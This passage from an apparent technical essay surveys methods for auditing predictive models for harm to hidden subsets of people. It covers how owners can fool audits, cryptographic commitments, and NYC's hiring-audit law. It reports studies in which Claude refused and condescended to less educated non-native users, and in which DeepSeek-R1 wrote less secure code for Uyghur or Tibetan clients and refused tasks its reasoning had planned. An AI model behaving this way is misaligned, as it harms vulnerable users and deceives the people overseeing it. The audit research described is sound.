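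Supporters of equal rates can reply that the departure from the true probabilities is intentional. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this reply. If past discrimination has lowered a group's salaries, a lender may have good reason to favour its members beyond what accurate scores would justify.

The right response to version B depends on why the scores are coarse. If credit histories separate R's repayers from its defaulters, better scores would satisfy both sides. If nothing separates them, the bank can equalise approval rates only by lending to about 98 residents at random, and 49 of them would default. Since each default wipes out the profit on 1.5 good loans, the bank would lose about as much as it earns on 25 good loans, and 49 households would have debts they couldn't pay. Unequal approval rates are therefore a good reason to investigate a model, but training the model to equalise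 them is risky.

O'Neill and Costello suggest another response, which is to make no prediction. If 100 people have identical records and 50 of them have the outcome, neither "yes" nor "no" for all of them fits the evidence, so the classifier abstains. For R, that could mean passing the applications to a loan officer who can ask for more information.

### Multi-group agnostic learning

A different approach is to ask whether some other available model would serve a group much better. Multi-group agnostic learning starts with a collection of groups G, a set of benchmark models H and a *loss*, which measures how bad a model's predictions are. For every group g in G, it requires

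loss of f on g ≤ lowest loss on g of any model in H + ε

The best benchmark can differ from group to group. Rothblum and Yona give the example of a small group and a large one that each have a different accurate model. Ordinary training could produce the large group's model, because the small group's errors hardly affect the average. The multi-group requirement rules this out. If the groups don't overlap, one can use each group's best model for its members. Overlapping groups are harder, because two models may disagree about people who belong to both groups.

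With squared error as the loss, the results for R are:

| Predictor | Average squared error in R |
|---|---|
| Version A | 0.81 |
| Version B | 0.25 |
| A benchmark that gives everyone 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A benchmark that gives 0.8 for a long credit history and 0.2 otherwise | 0.16 |

These figures assume, as before, that 80% of residents with a long credit history repay and 20% of the others do. Version A fails even against the benchmark that uses no information about individuals. Version B fails only if H contains a model that uses credit histories, or something equally informative, and ε is below 0.09.

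An auditor can therefore catch version B without describing R's repayers, by listing R as a group and including a good model in H, possibly a rival lender's. Sometimes the auditor doesn't even need to list R. Suppose G contains only S, and one benchmark copies the bank outside R and uses credit histories inside it. The benchmark's squared error on S is lower than the bank's by 0.065 in version A, which is easy to notice, but by only 0.009 in version B.

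The guarantee doesn't work for every loss. Suppose the loss is the false positive rate plus the false negative rate. In a group where a share b repays, approving someone with a probability p of repaying lowers the total if

p/b > (1 − p)/(1 − b)

which simplifies to p > b. An applicant with a 30% chance of repaying should then get a loan if the group's repayment rate is 20%, but not if it is 50%. If many such applicants belong to two overlapping groups with those rates, no predictor can do nearly as well as the best benchmark on both. With squared error, the best score for a person is always p, whichever groups that person belongs to.

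Rothblum and Yona prove that, for losses where each individual alone has exactly one best prediction, the guarantee is always achievable if and only if a best prediction for any population can be made from each person's own features and probability alone. Calibration error also meets this condition. For losses that meet it and that a sample can estimate reliably, the number of labelled cases needed grows only logarithmically with the numbers of groups and benchmarks, though it also rises as ε and the minimum mass shrink.

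The choice of G and H determines how much protection people get. Rothblum and Yona warn that someone who wants to discriminate could delete the features that identify a group, or fill H with models that are all bad for that group. They recommend scrutinising both choices separately from the result.

### Similar treatment for similar people

Individual fairness requires similar people to receive similar scores, whatever groups they belong to. Dwork, Hardt and their colleagues proposed it in *Fairness Through Awareness*, the paper that introduced subset targeting. The scores of any two people may differ by at most d(x, x′), a measure of how different they are for the purpose at hand, plus a small tolerance τ. This would protect R's residents directly, but somebody has to specify d for every possible pair.

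*Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (Kim, Reingold and Rothblum, 2018) proposed a weaker version called *metric multifairness*, which needs a panel of experts to rate only a random sample of pairs. The auditor chooses a class of *comparisons*, which are sets of pairs. Within each comparison, the average difference in scores can exceed the average distance by at most τ.

Suppose one comparison pairs residents of R with people elsewhere in S, all with long credit histories, and that everyone with a long history repays. If the experts consider these people alike, the distance between them is zero. Their scores differ by an average of 0.8 in version A and 0.4 in version B, so the bank fails in both. But if the comparisons can't use credit histories, they mix repayers with defaulters, and the large average distance can hide the unfair treatment.

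The audit needs no labels, which helps when the labels reflect past discrimination. If high interest rates caused R's defaults, the experts can take that into account. But they can also add their own biases, for example by relying on a skewed credit score. The guarantee also doesn't require a bank to distinguish between people, so a bank that gives everybody a score of 0.5 passes.

The number of judgements needed grows with log |C| / (γτ²), where γ is now the smallest share of sampled pairs that a comparison may cover. With 473,000 comparisons, γ = 0.01, τ = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, that is about 160,000 judgements, ignoring constant factors. Choosing the pairs so that every comparison covers at least 10% of them would reduce this to about 16,000, which is still a lot of work for a panel.

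### Outcome indistinguishability

Multiaccuracy makes real outcomes hard to tell from outcomes simulated with the bank's scores. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, extended this idea to auditors with more access to the predictor. They defined four levels:

- With *no access*, the auditor sees people's records and outcomes, real or simulated. Passing is equivalent to multiaccuracy.
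- With *sample access*, the auditor also sees the sampled people's scores. Passing is equivalent to multicalibration.
- With *oracle access*, the auditor can ask for the score of anyone, including people who don't exist.
- With *code access*, the auditor can read the whole program.

Oracle access can expose version B even if the auditor has no theory about credit histories, because the auditor can use the bank's own model as the test. The auditor takes the file of each person in R, changes the address to one elsewhere in S, and runs the bank's model on the edited file to get a new score. If files predict repayment in R the same way they do elsewhere, the new scores match real outcomes for 90% of R's residents, but they match outcomes simulated from the original score of 0.5 for only half. Since R is 2% of applicants, the difference across all applicants is 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008, so the bank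 fails at a tolerance of 0.005.

A predictor that passes this kind of audit is much harder to build. If the tests have size s and the tolerance is ε, a predictor of size about s/ε² is enough for the first two levels. For an auditor who makes q queries per test, the construction by Dwork and colleagues gives a predictor of size s · q^O(1/ε²), which grows extremely fast as ε shrinks. They also prove that, under plausible assumptions, any construction for the top two levels must have rapid growth of this kind. They take this as scientific support for giving auditors query access to the risk tools that courts use, because past predictions alone allow only the weaker tests.

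### The guarantees compared

In this table, we assume that the auditor can identify R but has no subset, test or comparison based on credit histories. The tolerances are the same as above. The last column is for a harmed subset unlike anything in the auditor's class.

| Guarantee | Version A | Version B | Subset outside the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiaccuracy | Passes, unless the tests use scores | Passes | Passes |
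| Calibrated multiaccuracy | Passes, unless the tests use scores | Passes | Passes |
| Multicalibration | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Equal approval rates | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Equal false positive rates | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Equal false negative rates | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Multi-group agnostic learning | Fails | Fails if a benchmark model uses credit histories | Fails if a benchmark model is clearly better on a larger listed group |
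| Metric multifairness | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Outcome indistinguishability with oracle access | Fails | Fails if files mean the same in R as elsewhere | Passes |

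## When the model's owner does not cooperate

The multiaccuracy guarantee holds for any predictor, even one that a hostile bank designed. But it covers only the function that the auditor measured, on people like those in the auditor's sample. An audit therefore assumes four things about the bank:

- It makes its real decisions with the function that the auditor tested.
- It gives the auditor the same scores that it would give anyone else.
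- It did not choose the people in the sample.
- It did not fit the predictor to the auditor's tests or labelled cases.

### How the guarantee lapses

Call the function that the auditor sees g and the one that real applicants face f. For any test c,

E[c · (f − y)] = E[c · (g − y)] + E[c · (f − g)]

The audit limits only the first term on the right. Suppose g scores R's 100 repayers at 0.9, while f, which is version A, scores them at 0.1. The test "residents of R with a long credit history" picks out exactly those 100 people, so the first term is −0.001 and the second is −0.008. The auditor measures −0.001 and passes the bank at a tolerance of 0.005, although the true value is −0.009. The result for R is the same whether the bank changed models after the audit or ran two at once.

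Version A can pass if the bank supplies a sample that leaves out only half of R's repayers, as with the incomplete list of repayers earlier.

The fourth assumption matters because a sample gives a reliable estimate only if the predictor doesn't depend on who is in the sample. A random sample of 3,000 applicants contains about 30 of R's repayers. If the bank knows which 30, their scores can't be used to estimate the scores of the other 70. If the bank knows only the class of tests, it has less freedom because it still has to pass every test, though it can choose victims outside the class.

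Owners can exploit such gaps. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) certified a model as over 99% accurate even though it was right less than 30% of the time on fresh data.

### Certifying every model that fits the answers

Yan and Zhang (*Active Fairness Auditing*, 2022) ask what an auditor can still guarantee if a company changes its model after the audit. They assume that the auditor knows what family of models the company uses, such as all linear rules, and that the new model comes from the same family. The new model must also give the same answers to the auditor's original queries, since the auditor could repeat them. An audit is *manipulation-proof* to within ε if its estimate is off by at most ε for every model that meets these conditions.

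They measure the gap in approval rates between two groups. Suppose the bank's model can be any function, and the auditor queries a random 1,000 of S's 2,000 members and finds that the bank approves 500. The auditor estimates S's approval rate at 50%, with a standard error of about one percentage point. But the bank could later switch to a model that keeps those 1,000 decisions and changes any of the others, so S's approval rate could then be anywhere from 25% to 75%.

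The auditor can need far fewer queries when the model comes from a narrower family. For some linear rules and well-behaved data, the auditor can learn nearly the whole rule with on the order of d · log(1/ε) well-chosen queries, where d is the number of features. With 20 features and ε = 0.01, that is about 90 queries, ignoring constant factors. Random sampling takes about 10,000 queries to estimate the gap that precisely, and the estimate may still not be manipulation-proof.

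Yan and Zhang describe the best possible strategy as a game. In each round, the auditor chooses a query, and an opponent chooses whichever answer leaves the most uncertainty while still fitting some model in the family. The number of rounds when both sides play optimally is the smallest number of queries that any method without randomness needs in the worst case. It is at most on the order of log |H|/ε², where |H| is the number of models in the family. Even approximating this number closely is computationally intractable under standard assumptions, so Yan and Zhang also give a randomised algorithm. It uses more queries but is practical when the auditor has good tools for fitting models in the family.

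Modern models are often flexible enough to fit almost any data. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) proved that if a model family can fit any data, no querying strategy beats random sampling. How precisely the auditor can estimate the gap between the groups then depends only on the share of each group queried. After querying 10% of both groups, the auditor still can't narrow the gap to a range smaller than 1.8, on a scale from −1 to 1. In their experiments, linear models allowed little manipulation on the larger datasets, while the most flexible tree-based models allowed almost the maximum on two of the three datasets. They argue that regulators need more than black-box access.

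Protecting a small subset in this way takes many queries. If the bank may use any function, each person the auditor hasn't queried could add 0.0001 to the size of a test's value. For the 100 residents of R with a long credit history, a tolerance of 0.005 therefore requires querying at least 50 of them. Doing the same for a hundred such subsets that together cover all applicants takes 5,000 queries, half the population. A certificate for the approval gap takes fewer queries but doesn't help the residents of R, because version A has no approval gap.

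### Using what the auditor already knows

An auditor who has labels can also check whether the bank's answers are plausible. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025), the auditor collects a labelled dataset and flags the owner if its answers disagree with the labels more often than a good model's would. An owner that alters its answers to even out approval rates usually has to give wrong answers for some people, which can reveal the manipulation. The dataset must be private, because an owner that knows which answers the auditor would find plausible can always choose some that are also fair.

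This method works better when the labels are far from parity, because the model's owner must then give many wrong answers to fake parity. It cannot detect a manipulated model when the labels already satisfy parity, as they do in the running example, where half of every group repays.

In simulated audits with census records and photographs of celebrities, owners could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. Enlarging the audit from 100 to 5,000 cases eventually exposed any hidden gap when the task was to recognise smiles, but not in the other three settings. Honest models make more mistakes on harder tasks, so the auditor has to tolerate more mistakes there.

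Private labels should help more in a multiaccuracy audit, which uses them in every test. To fake a pass, the bank has to predict which of R's residents will repay. A bank that knows too little about them can't do this, but the bank in version A already has the information it needs.

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) considers more than two groups and an owner that falsifies some answers. Each query contains one person from every group, and the owner reveals only how its decisions about them differ. The auditor rules out patterns of differences that don't fit the answers, then estimates the largest approval gap between any two groups. This can take far fewer queries than reconstructing the model.

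To handle false answers, the auditor repeats each query with similar people and takes the most common response. Suppose an audit would need 1,000 queries if the bank answered honestly, and similar people always get the same decision. To keep the chance of failure at 5%, the auditor needs, by the bound, about 34 repeats per query if a tenth of the answers are false, and about 530 if 40% are. In a test on the COMPAS data where each answer had a 40% chance of being falsified, the average error rose only from 0.019 to 0.021.

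The method also shows how the gap varies with features such as age or income, which could point the auditor to a harmed subset. If R is one of the groups, version B stands out, but version A still passes. The protection against false answers also requires that each query have less than an even chance of receiving one. A bank that lies only about R breaks that condition, even though it tells the truth about 98% of applicants, because repeating the query with R's other residents produces the same lie.

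### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography can hold the bank to one model without revealing it. To make a *commitment*, the bank publishes a string computed from its model. Nobody can work out the model from the string, and the bank can't later produce a different model that matches it. A *zero-knowledge proof* then lets the bank convince an auditor that a statement about the hidden model is true, without revealing anything else. For example, the bank can prove that an applicant's score came from the committed model.

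Existing systems prove different things. *FairProof* (2024) commits a company to using the same neural network for all its customers and proves that the company correctly computed a certificate of individual fairness. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound on unfairness from the model's parameters and aggregate information about its inputs, without using a specific dataset. *ZKBoost* (2026) covers an earlier step, proving that a model built with XGBoost, a popular decision-tree method, came from a committed training set, but not that the model is fair.

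Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, follow the model into use:

1. The bank commits to its model and a dataset of its own. It adjusts its decision thresholds for two groups and proves that their approval gap on that dataset is below a public limit.
2. Each time the bank answers an applicant, the applicant sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the query and the answer, which reveals neither.
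3. Later, the bank proves that the gap across all real queries is also below the limit. For a random sample of them, it must also prove that the committed model gave the recorded answer and that the record matches the applicant's fingerprint.

The last step protects against a flattering choice of dataset in the first. If the bank cheats by enough to change the gap by ε, checking ν queries from each group exposes it with a probability of at least

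1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν

With 3,800 queries from each group, a bank that shifts the gap by half a percentage point has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping detection.

In tests on a laptop, an applicant waited about a quarter of a second. For a simple logistic regression model, the first proof took between 10 seconds and 3 minutes, and the later audit took about 83 minutes. For a neural network with 42.5 million parameters, Franzese and colleagues estimate an average audit time of just under ten seconds per query. They report that FairProof takes about four minutes per query for a network with only 130 parameters.

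These checks would expose a bank that secretly used a different model for R. R makes up a tenth of S, so about 380 of the 3,800 sampled queries from S would come from its residents, and the bank couldn't prove that the committed model had produced the wrong answers among them. But if the bank commits to version A and uses it for everybody, every proof will be valid even though R's repayers can't get a loan, because version A passes every group-level check on S, including equalized odds, which the system can also prove.

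A proof about R would need a test for R. The bank could instead commit to its model and then prove its score for each person in the auditor's labelled sample. The auditor can then search those scores for a harmed subset as usual. At the speed of the 83-minute audit, 3,000 proofs for a logistic regression model would take about half an hour. Franzese and colleagues put one proof for a large image network at around nine minutes, so 3,000 would take almost 19 days on one machine.

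Luck and colleagues argue that the audit data must be independent of both the model and its training data, so the bank should commit before it sees any audit data. They prove that a model that passes such an audit will also have the audited property on new data from the same population, up to a small error. Of nine recent systems they examined, only three clearly gave this guarantee. None of the nine certifies multiaccuracy; four certify accuracy, three group fairness, one individual fairness and one the privacy of training data.

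### Secrecy, independent data and repeated audits

Other protections need less cryptography, or none. Each covers some of the four assumptions:

| Protection | Audited model stays in use | Same answers for the auditor | Bank didn't choose the sample | Model not fitted to the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret sample | No | No | No | Yes, until results reveal it |
| Independent data | No | No | Yes | Only if the bank hasn't seen the data |
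| Repeated audits | Yes, with a delay | Only if the bank can't recognise the queries | No | Only with fresh cases |
| Auditor runs a corrected predictor | Only if the bank's model is fixed | Yes, for scores sent to the auditor | No | No |
| Commitment and proofs | Yes | Yes | Only if the proofs cover independent data or all real applicants | Only if the bank commits first |

Keeping the test class secret is harder to justify than keeping the sample secret. A bank that wants to comply can't check itself against unknown tests, and a secret class can still miss the harmed subset. If the class is rich and public, the bank knows it has to treat every subset in it acceptably. The labelled cases should still stay private.

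A secret sample becomes less reliable as the auditor reports results, because each report tells the bank something about it. The earlier search over 473,000 tests needed about 3,400 labelled cases. Suppose the bank may submit up to ten models, each based on the results for the previous one. If the auditor says only "fail" each time, the same rough calculation gives about 3,800 cases. If the auditor also names the worst subset, the number rises to about 27,000, because the bank learns much more about the sample. A regulator usually has to say whom the bank harmed, so it should draw a new sample after each report.

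If the auditor collects its own data, the bank can't leave people out. For loans, the auditor could get labels from credit bureaus, which also cover rejected applicants. Franzese and colleagues object that this takes time and money, and that a dishonest auditor could submit skewed data. Their system avoids both problems by using the bank's real queries. But for most of these queries, nobody knows yet who will repay, so an approval gap is much easier to prove than multiaccuracy.

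A one-time audit can't cover changes that the bank makes afterwards, but audits that need fewer queries could be repeated more often. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) train two imitations of the audited model that roughly match all its answers so far, one with the largest possible gap between two groups and one with the smallest. The gap is the difference in how well the model ranks people in each group. They then query the cases on which the imitations disagree most. For a comment-moderation model with a built-in bias, estimating the gap to within 0.02 took 144 queries on average, compared with 5,956 for ordinary sampling balanced by group. For a commercial language model that guessed people's occupations from their biographies, it took 340 instead of 1,748. The method compares only two groups at a time, so the auditor would have to name R as one of them.

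Zhou and colleagues' betting method also suits repeated audits, because the auditor can check the results after every case. But if the auditor loses bets while the model is sound, a later problem takes longer to detect. In the earlier example, four wrong decisions in R were enough to reject the bank's claim. If the bank first makes correct decisions for 20 of R's residents and then switches to version A, rejecting the claim takes 14 wrong decisions. Zhou and colleagues also propose versions based on changepoint detection, which look for a point when the evidence starts to build up.

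Repeated audits work best when the bank can't tell them from ordinary business. According to Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, regulators currently have to notify companies before an audit. An auditor could instead ask real applicants for the scores they received and compare these with the answers the bank gives the auditor for the same files. That would expose different treatment without the auditor having to wait up to two years to learn who defaults.

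### Routing decisions through a corrected predictor

An auditor who has corrected the bank's scores could also run the corrected predictor. The bank would send each applicant's file and its own score to the auditor's system, and would have to use the corrected score it gets back. This protects applicants even if the bank refuses to retrain its model, and it lets the auditor see the scores the bank sends for real applicants.

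The correction is safe only while the bank's model stays the same. The earlier correction of version A moved R's low scorers from 0.1 to 0.64 and its high scorers from 0.9 to 0.36. Suppose the bank then fixes its model, so that R's repayers get 0.9 and its defaulters 0.1. The old correction would lower the repayers to 0.36 and raise the defaulters to 0.64. With a cut-off of 0.6, the bank would again refuse all of R's repayers and lend to all its defaulters, this time because of the auditor's correction. The bank should therefore commit to its model, and any change should trigger a new audit and a new correction.

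The bank could also still discriminate against R's residents after the auditor corrects their scores, by charging them more interest or losing their paperwork, so the auditor has to compare final decisions with the corrected scores. The auditor can't correct errors on a subset that its search can't find, such as one that the bank picked by a secret rule. Running the predictor also gives the auditor a conflict of interest, because it would later have to audit its own corrections.

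OATH can hold the bank to a corrected predictor without giving the auditor control of it. The bank keeps the model but has to prove that it uses the adjusted thresholds it committed to, which correct an approval gap between two groups. A multiaccuracy correction would add a series of small decision trees, and the bank would have to prove that it had applied them to each sampled applicant.

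## Documented failures on subsets, and what required audits would catch

The bank in the running example is invented, but researchers have measured real systems that work well on average and badly for some of their users. The three cases below involve photographs of faces, answers to questions, and computer code. No one has shown that the harm was intended in any of them.

### Face classifiers in 2018

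In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial services that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. They used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, the collection that Kim and colleagues later used as PPB. The error rates were:

| | Everyone | Women | Dark-skinned people | Dark-skinned women | Light-skinned men |
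|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 10.7% | 12.9% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 21.3% | 16.5% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 20.3% | 22.4% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's service was right 94% of the time overall but wrong about one dark-skinned woman in five, and a customer who saw only the overall figure would have missed this. It is only a loose example of subset targeting, because the service also did badly on women as a whole, and an ordinary comparison of men with women would have revealed a problem. That comparison would not have shown that the errors were concentrated among dark-skinned women, since it would have grouped them with light-skinned women, for whom the error rate was only 1.7%.

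Neglect explains these results well. Two standard collections of test faces were about 80% and 86% light-skinned, so a developer could get an excellent score without noticing the problem. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, the error rate for dark-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study hadn't covered, had rates of 31.4% and 22.5%, so publicity apparently got the named companies to improve their products. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the feature that guessed sex, so the original figures are out of date.

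### Language models and the user's background

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested whether chatbots give worse answers to some kinds of people. They put a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question, varying the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin, and compared the answers with those given without a biography. They gave GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3-8B, all current models at the time, 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams.

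On the misconception questions, all three models did significantly worse when the user had little education or wasn't a native English speaker. The effect was weaker on the science questions, where Claude did significantly worse for less educated users, Llama showed a marginal drop for those who were also non-native speakers, and GPT-4's small declines could have been chance. The biggest drop overall was for less educated non-native speakers. The user's country made essentially no difference to GPT-4 and Llama for highly educated users, so someone who tested only foreign PhD students would have found little wrong with either model.

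Claude also refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The other two models refused them no more often than anyone else. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals by hand and found condescending or mocking language in 44% of Claude's responses to less educated users, including imitations of broken English. Claude wouldn't discuss topics such as nuclear power, anatomy or the 9/11 attacks with some less educated users from Iran or Russia.

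Claude often answered the same question correctly when somebody else asked it, so ignorance of the subject can't explain those refusals. That resembles version A, where the model has the information it needs and still fails the people in R. Despite the word "targeted" in the paper's title, the experiment didn't measure intentions, so it doesn't show that anyone wanted this. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that the causes include biased training text and training on human ratings of models' answers. Raters who don't know a subject may reward answers that match their own misconceptions, and a model trained to avoid misleading people may learn to withhold answers from those who seem unlikely to understand them.

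The test was also artificial. Few people introduce themselves with a biography before asking a science question, although the setup is less far-fetched for chatbots that remember details from earlier conversations. A language model wrote most of the biographies, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues admit that these may be caricatures that exaggerate the effect. All the questions were in English.

More recently, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, used no biographies and instead varied the English of the request. They took real requests that Chinese speakers had sent to chatbots, mostly for help with writing, and had a language model translate each one into English at several levels of fluency. They then gave 5,000 of these translations to 34 open-weight models. The models mostly didn't copy spelling and grammar mistakes into their answers, but requests with poor vocabulary or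 organisation got answers with the same weaknesses. Raising one aspect of a request's fluency by a point on a four-point scale improved the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale, so going from the bottom to the top on one aspect would improve it by roughly 0.1 to 0.4 points.

The gap is modest, and some of it may not be unfair treatment. A badly organised request can make it unclear what the person wants, although human checkers gave the translations 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the original meaning. Another language model graded the answers, and its grades correlated only moderately with human grades (0.55). The study supports the general worry that newer models give worse answers to people with weaker English, but it doesn't test whether Claude's refusals, or the effects of education and nationality, have persisted.

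### Insecure code for disfavoured groups

The case that looks most like deliberate targeting concerns DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model released in January 2025. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike reports giving the model 50 programming tasks. The instructions also mentioned who the code was for, such as a bank based in Tibet or an organisation run by Uyghurs. These details had no bearing on the task. CrowdStrike tested 121 variations of each task five times, making 30,250 requests per model. A second language model rated how vulnerable each piece of code was. In the 85 cases that a human also rated, it identified vulnerable code correctly 91% of the time.

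Without any such details, 19% of the code was vulnerable. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though it works out at 43%. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. In a follow-up, DeepSeek-R1 built a website for a Uyghur community on which anybody could open the page for managing users' accounts. Its mistakes on a football fan club's site were far less serious.

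An ordinary benchmark would miss this. If one request in a hundred mentioned Tibet and got the worse code, the overall share of vulnerable code would rise from 19% to about 19.1%.

The headline figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each variation got 250 responses, so the difference between two of them has a standard error of nearly four percentage points. The Tibet result is only a little over two standard errors from the baseline, and among 120 comparisons, chance would produce one or two increases that large. These estimates are rough because they treat all the responses as independent. The pattern across several politically sensitive names is better evidence than any single percentage. The Islamic State, which was also on CrowdStrike's list, would be a useful comparison. If a model writes equally poor code for that group, it may be reacting to controversial groups in general, whether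 or not they are enemies of the Chinese government.

CrowdStrike favors the hypothesis that DeepSeek trained its model to follow the government's political line, as Chinese rules require. Under this hypothesis, the model learned to associate names such as "Uyghurs" with bad things, and the association affected unrelated work. CrowdStrike doesn't think that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code, but says it lacks the information to determine the cause.

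### What outputs reveal about intent

Outputs rarely show whether harm was intended, because malice and neglect can produce the same outputs. Suppose an auditor initially thinks insecure code for Tibet is ten times as likely to be a side effect of training as to be deliberate. If 27% of the code would be vulnerable under either explanation, measuring 27% leaves the odds at ten to one, however precise the measurement.

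A pattern shifts the odds only if one explanation predicts it better than another, and version A's pattern shifts them towards design. The DeepSeek results contain a hint against design. A saboteur would want code that runs properly and hides a subtle security hole, but in one of CrowdStrike's examples, the code for a Tibetan bank wasn't valid, so the customer would have noticed at once.

The same model's refusals look much more like policy. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. Its written reasoning sometimes included a statement that the group was sensitive and that helping might be against policy, followed by a full plan for the task, but the final answer was a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike ran the model without any outside filter, so the refusals must have come from the model's training. It is plausible that somebody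 at DeepSeek wanted the refusals but that nobody wanted the insecure code, so a single verdict on intent could be wrong even for one model and one group.

Establishing whether the discrimination was deliberate takes evidence beyond the model's outputs, such as training data, internal messages and staff testimony, which a regulator or court can demand. An audit for harm doesn't need to settle intent, because either way the repair starts from the finding that the model does worse for an identifiable set of people.

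### The rates New York City compares

These findings came from researchers and a security company that chose to look. A few laws now make companies look, and New York City's Local Law 144 is the most specific of them. It bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* gives 5 July 2023 as the date the rules took effect. (DCWP is the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law.)

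The details are in DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). If a tool picks candidates, the auditor calculates each category's *selection rate*, the share of its applicants who move forward. If the tool gives scores, the auditor calculates a *scoring rate*, the share who score above the median of all applicants. Either way, the auditor then computes

impact ratio = rate for the category / rate for the category with the highest rate

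The auditor does this for men and women, for seven categories of race and ethnicity, and for all 14 combinations of the two. Checking the combinations would catch the gerrymandering example, where the impact ratio for black women is zero. The audit doesn't cover age or disability.

To apply this audit to version A, suppose the 10,000 people are job applicants, the label is whether someone would do the job well, and the employer interviews everyone who scores 0.9. Let S be the Hispanic applicants, with R split evenly between men and women who are equally good at the job. Half of every category gets an interview, so every impact ratio is 1.00, the best possible result, even though the employer turns away everyone in R who would do the job well. The ratios are the same if the audit treats the tool as one that gives scores, because half of every category is also above the median.

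The other versions of the example do almost as well:

| | Impact ratio for S | Impact ratio for R, if it were a category |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Disguised redlining | 1.00 | 0 |
| Version B | 0.90 | 0 |

Adding districts to the list of categories would catch disguised redlining and version B but not version A. The audit compares only selection rates and doesn't measure who would have done the job well, partly because employers, like banks, have no outcome data on the people they reject.

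In comments on the draft rule, the auditing company Holistic AI warned DCWP that the scoring rate could be misleading when scores have two separate peaks. Suppose half of the men score 0.9 and half 0.4, while half of the women score 0.55 and half 0.1. With equal numbers of men and women, the median is about 0.48, so half of each sex is above it and the impact ratio is 1.00. But an employer that interviews everyone above 0.6 would see half of the men and none of the women.

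### Small categories and missing people

An auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but the published summary must still give the category's size and rate and the reason for leaving it out. The exemption can remove the most worrying ratio. In DCWP's worked example of about 2,600 applicants, only one of the 14 impact ratios for combinations of sex and race is below the federal guidelines' threshold of 0.8. That ratio is for Native American women, who number 17 and could therefore be left out.

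With 17 people, that ratio could easily be due to chance, so leaving it out makes some sense. But a percentage cutoff is a poor test of reliability. In a pool of 100,000 applicants, a category with 1,900 people falls below the cutoff, although its selection rate would have a standard error of only about one percentage point. In DCWP's other example, a category with four people out of 168 applicants is included.

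The audits leave out people who don't state their race or sex, apart from a count of how many there were. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all the audits they could find from the law's first 16 months, 116 in total, and found that leaving these people out could change the results. Suppose an audit shows that 450 of a group's 1,000 applicants moved forward, compared with half of the most successful group. The impact ratio is 0.90. If another 250 members of the group didn't state their race and none of them moved forward, the true ratio is 0.72.

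Gerchick and colleagues point out that Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer has to publish its ratios, but the law doesn't stop it from using a tool with a ratio of 0.3, though other discrimination laws might. They also found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500. The rest weren't necessarily breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

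### Enforcement in New York

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the first two years of enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. DCWP relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department.

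DCWP agreed to most of the recommendations, including written procedures and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients from November, reports that the agency has a larger budget, a new data analysis division and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. The firm lists algorithmic decision-making among the commissioner's early priorities. Better enforcement will help with missing and careless audits, but Version A would still pass because its audit is complete and correct.

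### The European Union's rules on bias

The EU's AI Act is broader, because it doesn't limit the harmed groups to a list of sexes and races. Providers of "high-risk" systems, which include tools for hiring and for assessing people's credit, must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must also take steps to correct those biases.

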